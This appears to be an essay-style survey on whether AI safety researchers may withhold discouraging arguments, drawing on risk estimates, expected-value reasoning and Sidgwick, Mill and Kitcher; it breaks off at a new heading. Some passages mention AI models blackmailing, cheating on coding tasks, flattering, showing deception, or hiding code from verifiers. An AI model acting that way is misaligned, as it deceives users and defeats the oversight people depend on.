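# Should AI safety researchers withhold arguments that weaken motivation for safety work?

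## What the question is, and how an argument can weaken motivation

AI safety work is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The people who do it worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work is on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People join this work, fund it or vote for it because they think the danger is serious and that effort can reduce it. Safety researchers sometimes come across arguments against either belief, and they disagree about whether they may withhold such arguments.

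Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. While checking a colleague's paper, they notice a good argument that one of the main routes to disaster is much less likely than everyone assumed. They spend a month trying to find a flaw in it, fail, and lower their estimate to 10%, which still looks terrible to them. But they realize that posting the argument might lead a student to pick another field, a donor to move a grant, or a lobbyist to quote it at a hearing. Nobody else seems to have noticed the argument. Should the researcher publish it?

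Real researchers have come close to this position. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A month earlier Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso had once written on a Future of Life Institute profile page that humanity would probably lose control of its future if things stayed as they were.

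A discouraging argument is an argument or finding, true or plausible, that would lower people's motivation to do, fund or support safety work. It can do so even if the case for the work still holds. Transformer pointed out, for example, that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

### What the arguments bear on

The value of one more person doing safety work is roughly the product of four factors: the chance of catastrophe if nobody adds any effort, the fraction of that chance that further work could remove, the person's share of that work, and the value of what is at stake. The case for doing the work depends on this product being greater than the value of whatever else the person could do in the same years. A discouraging argument lowers the estimate of one of these factors, makes the alternative look better, or gives a reason to wait.

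The bluntest of these arguments hold that the danger was never large. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI far more capable than people, built by anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The three object that the book predicts alien motives in trained AIs, yet the misbehaviour it cites from existing models (blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery) looks human. They add that if friendly behaviour in today's models cannot count against the theory, no available evidence can. They also reject the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection can act only through the genome, which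 holds little information, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every parameter directly. They therefore expect the behaviour developers train for to predict how an AI turns out far better than genes predict a taste for ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues' last main point is that developers will have more than one chance to get alignment right. They expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and in which developers keep finding and fixing faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment has to work on the first try, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone would do so before anyone could correct it. The essay by Barnett and colleagues was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good using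 evidence and reasoning and that has funded much early safety work. One reader there replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case its absence today is weak evidence.

Someone can fully accept that AI is dangerous and still think the danger is too distant to work on. The economist Robin Hanson told interviewers in 2019 that he expected AI progress to be incremental, with timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) on the order of centuries. He thought most of the resources would do more good later, when the problem was better defined. By 2025, the long timelines in this argument had become much shorter. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a debate at the research group Epoch AI between two of the Mechanize authors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, about when AI will push US economic growth above 5%. Erdil's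 median was 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

A more popular thought among people inside the field is that somebody will solve the problem anyway. The research group AI Impacts sought out researchers who held this view, and Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, described conversations with five relative optimists: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hanson. Their optimism often rested on the expectation that advanced AI will arrive gradually and that developers will fix faults as they find them. Bergal was struck by how little of this depended on technical knowledge of alignment. An economist or a sociologist might be better able to judge whether engineers will repair a broken system properly or patch it and ship it again.

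The interviews are also the source of a much-quoted estimate. In a newsletter summary, Shah gave a chance of around 90% that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future. The figure depended heavily on AI developing gradually. If AI instead advanced in a sudden leap, Shah guessed a 70% chance of doom, with much more uncertainty. In the discussion under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah warned readers not to treat the 90% as precise, because on another day the answer might have been 80% or 95%. Shah added that it covered only AI systems pursuing goals that are not humanity's own. Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring the loss down to 5%. That estimate is optimistic, but it is also a strong argument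 for safety work, because the work could prevent half of the loss.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, expressed similar optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike wrote that fairly simple changes to training had reduced one class of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models to roughly zero, and reported feeling more hopeful than ever. But Leike also wrote that nobody has yet solved the hard part, which is overseeing systems whose actions people can no longer understand.

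An argument can weaken motivation by making people despair as well as by reassuring them. Defeatism, giving up on a problem because one believes nothing will help, can rest on careful reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs an argument that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Nobody has kept any complex program free of bugs indefinitely, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code where no verifier will look. Yampolskiy compares the goal to a perpetual motion machine. The post *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that we have not, but it gives more political reasons for pessimism, including weakened company commitments, faster AI progress,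 ambitious research that has mostly not paid off, and a US administration opposed to "AI safety" by name.

The effect of such an argument depends on the kind of safety work. Christiano observed that even a finding that alignment is impossible could help, because nobody wants to build an AI that nobody can align, and people who knew this might agree not to try. The same paper could lead researchers to give up alignment work and lead other people to campaign for a ban.

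People who accept that safety work matters may still doubt that their own contribution does. Hanson thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people attend to the problem, but not worth much more effort than that for now, which gives anyone beyond the first hundred little reason to join. Shah, himself an AI safety researcher, summarised that interview for the newsletter's readers and agreed with almost all of it, although it was "(kind of)" an argument against doing AI safety research at all. In a newer version of the argument, effort is scarce, but somewhere other than technical research. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that the outcome now depends on the beliefs of some 100 to 1,000 influential people, and a technical researcher who believes this may doubt that more experiments would help.

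Finally, an argument can make another cause look better without changing any estimate of AI risk. Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* proposes redirecting the effort that alignment no longer needs to causes such as ending factory farming, protecting the welfare of digital minds and preventing bioterrorism. Koçak and colleagues note that other critics call the focus on extinction a diversion from nearer harms such as lost jobs and misinformation.

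Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogued sceptics' arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorting them by the type of mistaken thinking they saw in each. They put Shah's 90% in the section on illusions about time. This sorting doesn't help a researcher who suspects that an argument is correct. The researcher usually can't look up the answer either. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments from the podcast and found that the two sides on existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and seldom over present facts.

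### What a researcher might do with one

The researcher whose estimate fell to 10% could lie and tell a journalist that it is still 20%. They could also say only true things, but select them so that the journalist believes 20%. Such misleading emphasis is hard to prove, as a dispute over the advocacy group ControlAI shows. In the comments under Gabriel Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), a critic called the group's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading, saying that it cherry-picked statistics and that its page left out the real motive, which was to slow AI down. Alfour, who designed ControlAI's current campaign, denied that it had misled anyone.

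Researchers can withhold an argument with a clearer conscience if they simply stay silent, at least until someone asks about it directly. They then have to answer, openly decline to answer, or lie.

Instead of withholding an argument entirely, researchers can delay publishing it or circulate it privately, and both practices are common and often innocent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues and released a public adaptation about a month later. Leike wrote an internal memo in 2025, when new models were showing worrying rates of deception, and mentioned it publicly only after the worry had eased. AI Impacts had no plan to publish its interviews with optimists when it held them, and it let the interviewees edit the transcripts before publication. None of this shows an intention to manage anyone's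 morale, but a researcher with that intention could use the same channels, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

In all these cases, people decide what to do with an argument of their own. Withholding means choosing not to publish or mention it. Suppression means acting to stop other people from making an argument, by pressuring them, refusing to publish them, or threatening their funding or standing. When one person withholds an argument, everyone else is still free to find the same flaw. Suppression also works against others who find it, and it overrides the judgement of someone who has decided to speak. A person could consistently think withholding is permissible and suppression is outrageous.

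Suppression can be hard to identify when funding is involved. Dropping a project because the work is poor isn't suppression, but a funder who dislikes the conclusions may give poor work as the reason. Grantees can also fall silent without being threatened. One AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington, who thought lawmakers had skipped the question of whether the existential danger is real, would speak to the reporter of *DC vs. Silicon Valley* only anonymously, "to avoid losing funding". This is evidence that the researcher was afraid, but it doesn't show whether any funder had given cause for the fear.

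### Who hears it

Fellow researchers are best able to find a flaw in a discouraging argument, and they lose the most time if the argument is sound and nobody tells them. They also seem to want to hear such arguments. Bergal reported that the interviewees called, unprompted, for more engagement between optimists and pessimists. Shah and Gleave said they understood other people's reasons less well than they would like, and Hanson complained that years of criticism had drawn little reply.

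Funders depend on researchers for advice on where to give next, and the sums are large. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the AI safety grants of one foundation, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million. The researcher's own salary may depend on the advice. Garriga-Alonso gave this as a reason to publish while still unsure, since people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger.

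Some omission is unavoidable with policymakers. The writer of a briefing may get five paragraphs on AI risk, which leave out nearly everything, so the question is which omissions would mislead a minister. The public hears even less, mostly second-hand, and researchers have little control over what reaches it. Hanson worried that AI safety has thousands of "fans" who turn a careful estimate into a confident prediction of doom. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll that suggests the public is already fairly sympathetic, with 80% of Americans wanting rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

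An argument written for one of the four audiences can also reach the others. A senator's staff, for example, can easily find an essay that a researcher posted online for colleagues. Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", meaning a risk of harm from spreading true information, fits this worry, though people disagree about whether a discouraging argument counts as one.

### The same choice in reverse

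Researchers also withhold beliefs that are too alarming. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were urged to speak their minds. They suggested only that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official turned out to be more worried than that, about superintelligence wiping everyone out. Alfour accuses many policy organisations of being similarly reticent with lawmakers, and Connor Leahy and Alfour have called some of it lying.

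The people at that dinner and the researcher with the halved estimate both predict how listeners will respond to an honest statement and adjust what they say accordingly. If high stakes justify hiding a low estimate from a senator who might lose interest, they would seem to also justify hiding a high one from a senator who might stop taking meetings. Anyone who excuses only one of these needs a better reason than its effect on the senator's support for safety work.

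## The case for withholding

A defender of withholding can argue that wrongly reassuring people about AI is much more dangerous than wrongly alarming them. If people stop worrying because of an argument that turns out to be wrong, the world may suffer a catastrophe that more effort would have prevented, whereas withholding a correct argument wastes some money and some careers. On this view, researchers may hold reassuring arguments to a stricter standard than alarming ones before sharing them.

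### Unequal stakes

The trade-off depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the researcher's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the discouraging argument is right, and *b* the chance that the audience will believe it. Let *W* be the cost of the safety effort that people waste if the argument is right and they never hear it. Let *L* be the cost of the safety effort that the world loses if the argument is wrong and people believe it. Compared with silence, publishing then has an expected value of

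*b* × [*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*]

and it beats silence only when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *W*). The chance of belief, *b*, changes how much depends on the decision, but it doesn't change which option is better.

Suppose a donor is about to give $10 million to safety work and would otherwise spend it on malaria nets, which would do 1 unit of good. If the argument is right, the safety grant achieves nothing, so *W* is 1. If the argument is wrong, the grant does 101 times as much good as the nets, so *L* is 100. For a researcher who is 90% sure of the argument and thinks the donor has a 50% chance of believing it, the expected value of publishing is 0.5 × (0.9 − 10), or −4.55. Publishing would do more harm than good on average, even though the argument is very probably right. The researcher would have to be more than 99% sure of the argument for publishing to do more good than harm.

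This argument is powerful, but it probably justifies too much. Hardly any argument about the future of AI deserves 99% confidence, so researchers who followed the rule would withhold almost every discouraging argument, including the good ones. The same arithmetic would justify lying to the donor or threatening a colleague who planned to publish.

The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the donor's second choice were preventing engineered pandemics, which might also threaten humanity's survival, *L* might be only 4, and the researcher could publish with any credence above 80%. With *L* at 9, the threshold is 90%. A researcher whose credence varied from day to day as much as Rohin Shah's optimism did would decide to withhold an argument one day and publish it the next.

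So far the formula assumes that the audience is as likely to believe a wrong argument as a right one. That may be fair for a busy senator, but other researchers are supposed to catch mistakes. In the malaria nets example, with the same 90% credence, suppose that experts have a 50% chance of accepting the argument if it is right but only a 2% chance if it is wrong. The expected gain from publishing is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, so publishing is now the better choice. Unequal stakes therefore give a researcher much less reason to withhold an argument from colleagues than from politicians.

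*W* also looks small partly because the silent researcher doesn't bear it. It falls on the donor, the families who got no nets and the student who chose the wrong field, and the researcher may even gain from the donor's worry. Some of the wasted effort is also safety work. Colleagues who never hear that one route to disaster is unlikely will keep guarding it when they could be guarding a more dangerous one. *W* then includes the same kind of loss as *L*, and the two are less unequal.

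The most serious problem with withholding is that it can protect the very belief used to justify it. Jessica Taylor's *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an imaginary charity that rescues drowning puppies. The charity says it saved 2,170 puppies for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter, who has talked to former employees, calculates that it saved 138. Quinn answers that, true or not, Carter shouldn't say so, because the charity is good and will lose donations. But Carter's number casts doubt on whether the charity is good, so Quinn is using that belief to exclude evidence against it.

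A reader argued in the comments that if people suppress the evidence against X, belief in X becomes unreliable and so can't justify the suppression. Withholding creates the same problem when many people do it. A safety researcher assigns a high value to *L* because they believe the danger is large, and that belief depends partly on what colleagues have chosen to publish. Suppose five researchers start with a risk estimate of 20%, and each finds a different, independent and sound argument that halves it. Each arrives at 10%, thinks the stakes are still enormous, and says nothing, although someone who had heard all five arguments would put the risk at about 0.6%.

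Another commenter doubted that suppressing dissent always makes a belief unreliable. Historians established the facts of the Holocaust before any country restricted its denial, so a ban wouldn't make belief in it unreliable. The commenter still opposes such bans. Someone replied that strong unfiltered evidence can justify suppression, but that fewer people will have such evidence as time passes. Nobody has completed a comparable inquiry into AI risk. The question is mostly about the future, and evidence on it is still arriving.

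The blogger Scott Alexander thought Quinn should have made a better argument, one based on uncertainty. In a comment under the dialogue, he suggested that Carter should publish if 90% confident that the charity was bad, but that 55% would make it a tough call. Carter might then first ask trusted friends, ask the charity for an explanation, or publicly ask whether anyone could make sense of its figures. In the formula, anyone who would publish at 90% but not at 55% is treating *L* as between 1.2 and 9 times *W*. These intermediate steps are also useful for AI arguments, since they let other people test the argument before the senator hears it.

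### Esoteric morality

A researcher who withholds arguments can't easily announce it, because listeners who knew about the policy would wonder what else they weren't hearing. To justify withholding, the researcher therefore needs esoteric morality, the view that an act can be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong to do or recommend it openly.

The classic statement comes from Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, judged acts by how much happiness they produce. He first set aside the ordinary exceptions to moral rules, such as lying about how you voted in a secret ballot. A man who tells this lie can accept everyone else doing the same, since such lies help to keep the ballot secret. Sidgwick was more interested in acts that do good only because few people do them. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. People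 may choose celibacy, although the human race would end if everyone chose it, because there is no danger that everyone will.

Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something, and privately recommend it, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and that it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He also accepted the odd consequence that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. A safety researcher could similarly reason that science depends on people in general reporting evidence against their own side, but will survive one omission.

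Sidgwick himself gave the main reason to doubt this. Celibacy can be openly acceptable because people's wish to marry doesn't depend on believing they ought to. But people tell the truth largely because they think lying is wrong, and this motive would fade if everyone thought lying was fine. Sidgwick wrote that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse their own false statements in this way, because they would have to expect everyone in the same position to reason the same way. He thought that even in his own society, a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that breaking such a rule would do no harm on the whole.

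AI safety is closer to Sidgwick's imaginary community of utilitarians than Victorian England was, because many of the effective altruists in the field reason about consequences in much the same way. If one of them finds a good reason to withhold a discouraging argument, the others will probably find it too. Sidgwick was writing about false statements, which are worse than silence, but silence also does more damage when everyone adopts it.

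The fullest modern defence of the view is *Secrecy in consequentialism*, by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010). They apply it to a well-known objection to consequentialism, the theory that acts are right when their results are at least as good as those of any alternative. In this case, a surgeon could let a patient die during a delicate operation and use the organs to save four others, and nobody would ever suspect. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the patient would be right. They say it seems monstrous because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and they would not recommend it to others.

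In his reply to the paper, *Publicity in morality*, the philosopher Brad Hooker (2010) notes that the paper accepts strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. So even modern defenders of esoteric morality reserve it for exceptional cases, and withholding safety arguments is a poor fit for those cases. The surgeon knows that the four patients will live and that nobody will find out, but a safety researcher can't be sure that silence will prevent anything, and a colleague may publish the same argument next month.

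Climate ethics has a closer parallel. If one person's emissions make no difference to the harm, a consequentialist seems to have no objection to one more flight, yet telling everyone so might lead to many more flights. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether Sidgwick's idea could help with this problem. Someone who doubts that one more safety researcher matters is in a similar position.

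Bernard Williams made the best-known objection to esoteric morality, which he called "Government House utilitarianism" after the residences of British colonial governors. Under such a system, only the officials may know the real reasons for the rules, and everyone else follows whatever morality the officials find useful. Williams thought a theory that needed this division was objectionable for that reason alone. A consequentialist can answer that elitism and manipulation are usually wrong because of their effects, so calling a policy elitist doesn't refute it when its effects are good.

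The answer is fair in theory, but it leaves open who checks the governors. For a student about to spend ten years on alignment, the withheld argument bears on whether that sacrifice makes sense, and the student knows far better than the researcher what else they might do with the time. Safety researchers have no colonial power over the student, who is a volunteer. But the student gives up those years relying on what the researchers say, which makes the omission harder to excuse.

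Defending secrecy in public also gives people a reason to doubt the defender's sincerity. Caplan noticed that Singer, who had once held that people must give away all their surplus wealth, asked in a debate for roughly 10% of income. After finding the 2010 paper, Caplan decided it was "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. One of Caplan's readers suggested that Singer had merely changed his emphasis. Singer can't easily settle the matter by denying Caplan's charge, since he would also deny it if he were following the theory. He hasn't hidden the theory, though. In an interview that Caplan reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer said that the paper had become a chapter of a book and urged listeners to order the book.

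### Harmful dissent

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for holding back, which doesn't require secrecy. In *An Argument About Free Inquiry* (1997) and again in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he asked whether scientists should investigate claims that a disadvantaged group is by nature less able. He argued that they have a moral duty not to when two asymmetries hold. The first is that existing prejudice leads people to give evidence for such a claim more weight than it deserves. The second is that the group would lose a great deal if belief in the claim spread but gain little from evidence against it.

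This argument adds to the expected-value argument a reason to think that the audience will believe a wrong claim too easily. AI risk clearly has something like Kitcher's second asymmetry, since a false reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm. It is less clear that it has the first, an audience too ready to believe the claim. Wishful thinking and commercial interest may make people too ready to accept that AI is safe, but people in the safety field may be too slow to accept it because they have built careers and friendships around the danger.

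Kitcher also opposed turning the duty into a ban, because he thought that if governments prohibited the research, prejudiced people would conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth. His argument therefore supports withholding but counts against suppression. Taylor reaches a similar position in the dialogue, where Carter agrees that people may privately weigh the consequences before they speak. Carter objects to people who answer someone else's argument by saying that it does harm.

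Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) went further and asked when dissent damages science itself. Their case was climate science, where researchers had to spend time answering unfounded objections, and where personal attacks made some of them afraid to state their conclusions forcefully. They proposed that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
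- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research tolerates risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers, such as the risk of needless regulation.
- Producers and the public are largely different people.

The second condition protects a researcher who spent a month looking for a flaw in a good argument and found none. Biddle and Leuschner described bad research on a dangerous subject and did not conclude that anyone should silence it. Their account gives no reason to withhold a careful argument just because it is discouraging.

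In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no workable test identifies which dissent is careless or self-interested enough to justify pressure on critics. Motives are hard to establish, and a dishonest critic can still raise a sound objection. Scientists disagree about standards, and some valuable dissent breaks them. People also disagree about which errors are severe and who should bear the risk of them, because these judgements depend on values. Trying to stop bad dissent is therefore likely to deter some good dissent.

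Their reply is even stronger for AI than for climate. Climate scientists have long temperature records and shared methods for analysing them, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have few agreed standards, and each side accuses the other of violating them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize accuse the other side of breaking scientific standards when they complain that nobody can test the theory of doom, though they may themselves look like producers playing down a public risk. Anyone applying the four conditions would first have to decide who was right about AI.

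### Audiences that reason badly

Some listeners might draw the wrong conclusion even from a sound argument. One commenter on Taylor's dialogue gave the example that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming less valuable than people suppose. The commenter believed this was perfectly correct but was willing never to say it. The commenter expected many listeners to respond by deciding that advanced AI wasn't coming, and cared much more about people being right about AI than about the returns from climate work.

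Zack Davis, another regular on the site, restated this in general terms. A speaker believes that X implies Y, but listeners who are emotionally attached to not-Y will reject X if they hear this. A speaker who cares most about X therefore never mentions the connection. Davis called this a "marketing algorithm" because it would work just as well for selling Coke to loyal Pepsi drinkers. He distinguished giving people information they can think with, which he called informing, from trying to control what they conclude, which he called persuading.

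The first commenter thought this was unfair, because keeping quiet about an argument that would make people stupid in a particular way is different from hiding one because it would give them a good reason to leave one's side. The commenter worried that someone with the power to deploy a dangerous technology might never look into vital ideas because they had vaguely heard the ideas were disreputable. Davis conceded part of this. If a listener can't weigh the reasons as an equal, it may be right to bypass their defences, as long as the speaker keeps track of how much this distorts the picture.

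They never fully settled who such listeners are. A third participant said less to larger audiences, because they follow less of the reasoning and can't ask questions. Davis leaned toward the opposite view, because the more public a piece of writing is, the more of its readers will know things the writer doesn't. Both observations are true of an essay about AI risk, which may reach a specialist who can find its mistakes and a lobbyist who will quote half a sentence out of context.

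The third participant made a distinction that is important for discouraging arguments. They were willing to stay silent when people might misunderstand them and damage a good policy. But staying silent because people would understand correctly, and support the policy less, seemed to them "commons destroying" and a breach of their own integrity. A student who hears that the risk has fallen from 20% to 10% and concludes that it is zero has made a mistake, but one who decides that malaria is now the better cause may have understood perfectly. The researcher has reason to worry about the first student's reasoning, and a clearer explanation might be enough to correct it. Only experiments can show how common each response is.

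Researchers can also share an argument with some audiences and not others. Jeff Kaufman, whose comment under the dialogue grew into *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), thought Taylor's puppy charity was too easy a case because exposing it would obviously do good. He imagined a small trial of a new infant vaccine that finds more autism in the vaccinated group. The result is probably a fluke, and headlines about it could do great harm. Kaufman thought the researcher should tell other scientists and the drug regulator and try to repeat the trial, but not tell the newspapers. Taylor agreed that this could be sensible, but warned that the researcher should first let the result change their own mind a little, because other scientists might be hiding similar results.

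Kaufman's advice is harder to follow when the audience that matters most is the public. In a 2019 comment, Davis said that people who would react irrationally "don't matter", and asked whether anyone was planning to solve alignment by lobbying Congress. In 2024 someone replied that lobbying Congress to halt the scaling of AI was now part of the plan, and called 2019 "a more innocent time". Researchers have to care more about people who will hear only a headline as safety comes to depend more on politics.

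Defenders of withholding add that the public debate is already lopsided. AI companies have products to sell and far more money than the groups that warn about AI, so they can make sure that everyone hears the reassuring arguments. This is plausible, although the worried side has rich funders too. But if companies will spread reassurance anyway, one researcher's silence keeps few people from hearing it. A lobbyist would get more use out of quoting a worried researcher than a chief executive. Still, the researcher is the only person in this debate likely to explain, along with the good news, that a 10% chance of catastrophe is terrible.

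## The case for open debate

Supporters of open debate think a researcher who finds a good discouraging argument should publish it and let others look for the flaw. They have several independent reasons, some of which apply to anyone who speaks in public and others only to researchers.

### Mill on silencing and silence

The best-known defence of free discussion is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that governments and publics that silence unpopular opinions assume they are infallible, because they decide a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. He expected the reply that governments can also be wrong about taxes and wars, yet still have to act on their best judgement. He answered that we may act on a belief because nobody has managed to refute it, but only if we have let people try.

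The researcher who halved their risk estimate doesn't seem to assume infallibility, since they think the discouraging argument is probably right and withhold it because it might be wrong. But Mill also objected to protecting a belief because it is useful, since an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth and depends partly on its truth. The researcher's estimate of how much the world would lose if safety work shrank is open to dispute in the same way, and others can't correct it if the researcher keeps their reasons private.

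Mill illustrated how badly such judgements can go with the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history. The emperor believed that reverence for the Roman gods held society together, so he authorised the persecution of Christians out of a sincere sense of duty.

Mill's charge of infallibility counts much less against withholding than against suppression, because a person who keeps quiet persecutes nobody. But some of his other objections do apply to withholding. He thought that social stigma silenced more people in the England of his day than the law did, and that thinkers kept their real convictions private and argued in public from premises they no longer believed. As a result, he argued, nobody discussed heretical opinions thoroughly, and the bad ones survived along with the good. He also counted suppressing facts or arguments among the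 gravest offences against fair debate, though he admitted that people constantly do it in good faith, and he didn't want the law to interfere.

Mill's second main argument applies even if the safety field is right about everything. He argued that a true belief nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma". People forget the reasons for it, then much of its meaning, and may drop it when they hear the first plausible objection. This gives even a very worried researcher a practical reason to publish. Donors who have already heard a good case for optimism, along with the replies, should be less likely to give up on safety work when a company lobbyist presents that case. Mill's evidence was mostly religious history, so this is a guess about donors, but it is at least as plausible as the guess that they will all leave if researchers publish.

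Mill also considered a compromise in which only experts hear the objections. The Catholic Church allowed trusted clergy to read heretical books to answer them, and kept the books from almost everyone else. Jeff Kaufman's advice about the vaccine trial, to tell scientists and the regulator but not the newspapers, is a milder version of this. Mill objected that writings read by the educated can't in practice be kept from everyone else. This is even more true of essays that researchers post online.

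### Choosing what to work on

Researchers need accurate beliefs to choose their projects, a reason for openness that preachers and politicians mostly lack. In June 2023 Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a graph of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP and finally impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Olah wanted people to assign probabilities across the scale and to work on narrowing that distribution.

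*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the difficulty of alignment with that of past problems, using rough estimates of effort that its author got largely from AI models. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, and all the rocketry behind the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. P versus NP has had only a few thousand, because it seems to need new ideas that more people and money can't easily produce. The author argues that clear evidence that alignment is as hard as Apollo would justify far more funding, and that clear evidence that it is at least as hard as P versus NP would make a pause in AI development the only rational course.

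Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) likewise describes how the company's work would change depending on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the company might focus on the risk of misuse and on AI's effects on society. In intermediate cases, it would look for safe ways to train powerful AI. If alignment is practically impossible, it would collect evidence of this and raise the alarm.

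Consider a team of 20 researchers with three lines of work. Some improve existing training methods, which is what the team needs if alignment is as easy as the steam engine. Some look for ways to oversee systems smarter than people, which is the Apollo case. The rest gather evidence for a halt, in case the problem is as hard as P versus NP or worse. Suppose each line helps only in its own case, success matters equally in all three, and every doubling of the people on a line adds the same amount of value. The team then wants to maximise

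*p*₁ log *n*₁ + *p*₂ log *n*₂ + *p*₃ log *n*₃

where each *p* is the probability of a case and each *n* is the number of people preparing for it. The best choice is to divide the people in proportion to the probabilities. Now somebody finds a reassuring argument that ought to change the probabilities as follows.

| | Steam engine | Apollo | P versus NP or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the argument | 20%, 4 people | 50%, 10 people | 30%, 6 people |
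| With the argument | 50%, 10 people | 40%, 8 people | 10%, 2 people |

If the argument is sound and its finder hides it, the team keeps the first division, and its 20 people achieve only as much, on average, as about 15 people divided correctly. If the argument is flawed and the team believes it, the loss is almost the same. *L* is therefore about equal to *W* in the earlier formula for unequal stakes, so the finder should publish at any credence in the argument above roughly 50%. The threshold was 99% for the donor choosing between safety work and malaria nets. Even if success in the steam engine case mattered only a tenth as much as in the others, the team's threshold would rise only to about 59%.

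The example assumes that all 20 people keep working on AI safety. If a mistaken argument made half of them leave, it would do much more damage.

Evan Hubinger published an update of this kind in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In early 2024, Hubinger had listed three ways that training might produce a misaligned AI, and gave the first, which involves learning to predict text, a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem. The essay, from late 2025, lowered this to 1–5%, even though its purpose was to explain why alignment is still worrying. The largest of the three risks, at 20–25%, came from training AIs on long tasks that reward gaining money and power. Hubinger thought developers had barely begun such training, so the absence of trouble was little comfort. A reader could use both the lowered estimate and the warning about long tasks to decide what to study next.

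Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. This is a good reason to discount reassuring evidence, but colleagues who hear the evidence can discount it themselves, and they may find a better reason to reject it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used to think that Eliezer Yudkowsky should have shown more humility before telling alignment researchers that their project would probably fail. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), he explains that Olah's graph changed his mind. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky had gone along with a more hopeful consensus, a developer might one day release an AI that had only looked safe in the laboratory. Häggström thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted an expert's honest judgement anyway.

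Häggström distinguished, however, between doubting that anyone can solve alignment and doubting that companies and countries can agree not to build dangerous AI. An agreement depends on trust. If each participant in a race believes that the others won't hold back, each has less reason to hold back, so undue pessimism can be self-fulfilling. He criticised the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner for treating it as impossible that the Chinese government would choose restraint unless the United States forced it to. Anyone who wants to publish an argument that cooperation is hopeless should therefore consider how it will affect the chance of cooperation. But Häggström himself criticised Aschenbrenner's argument openly, after praising the rest of Aschenbrenner's report.

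### Starting from the conclusion

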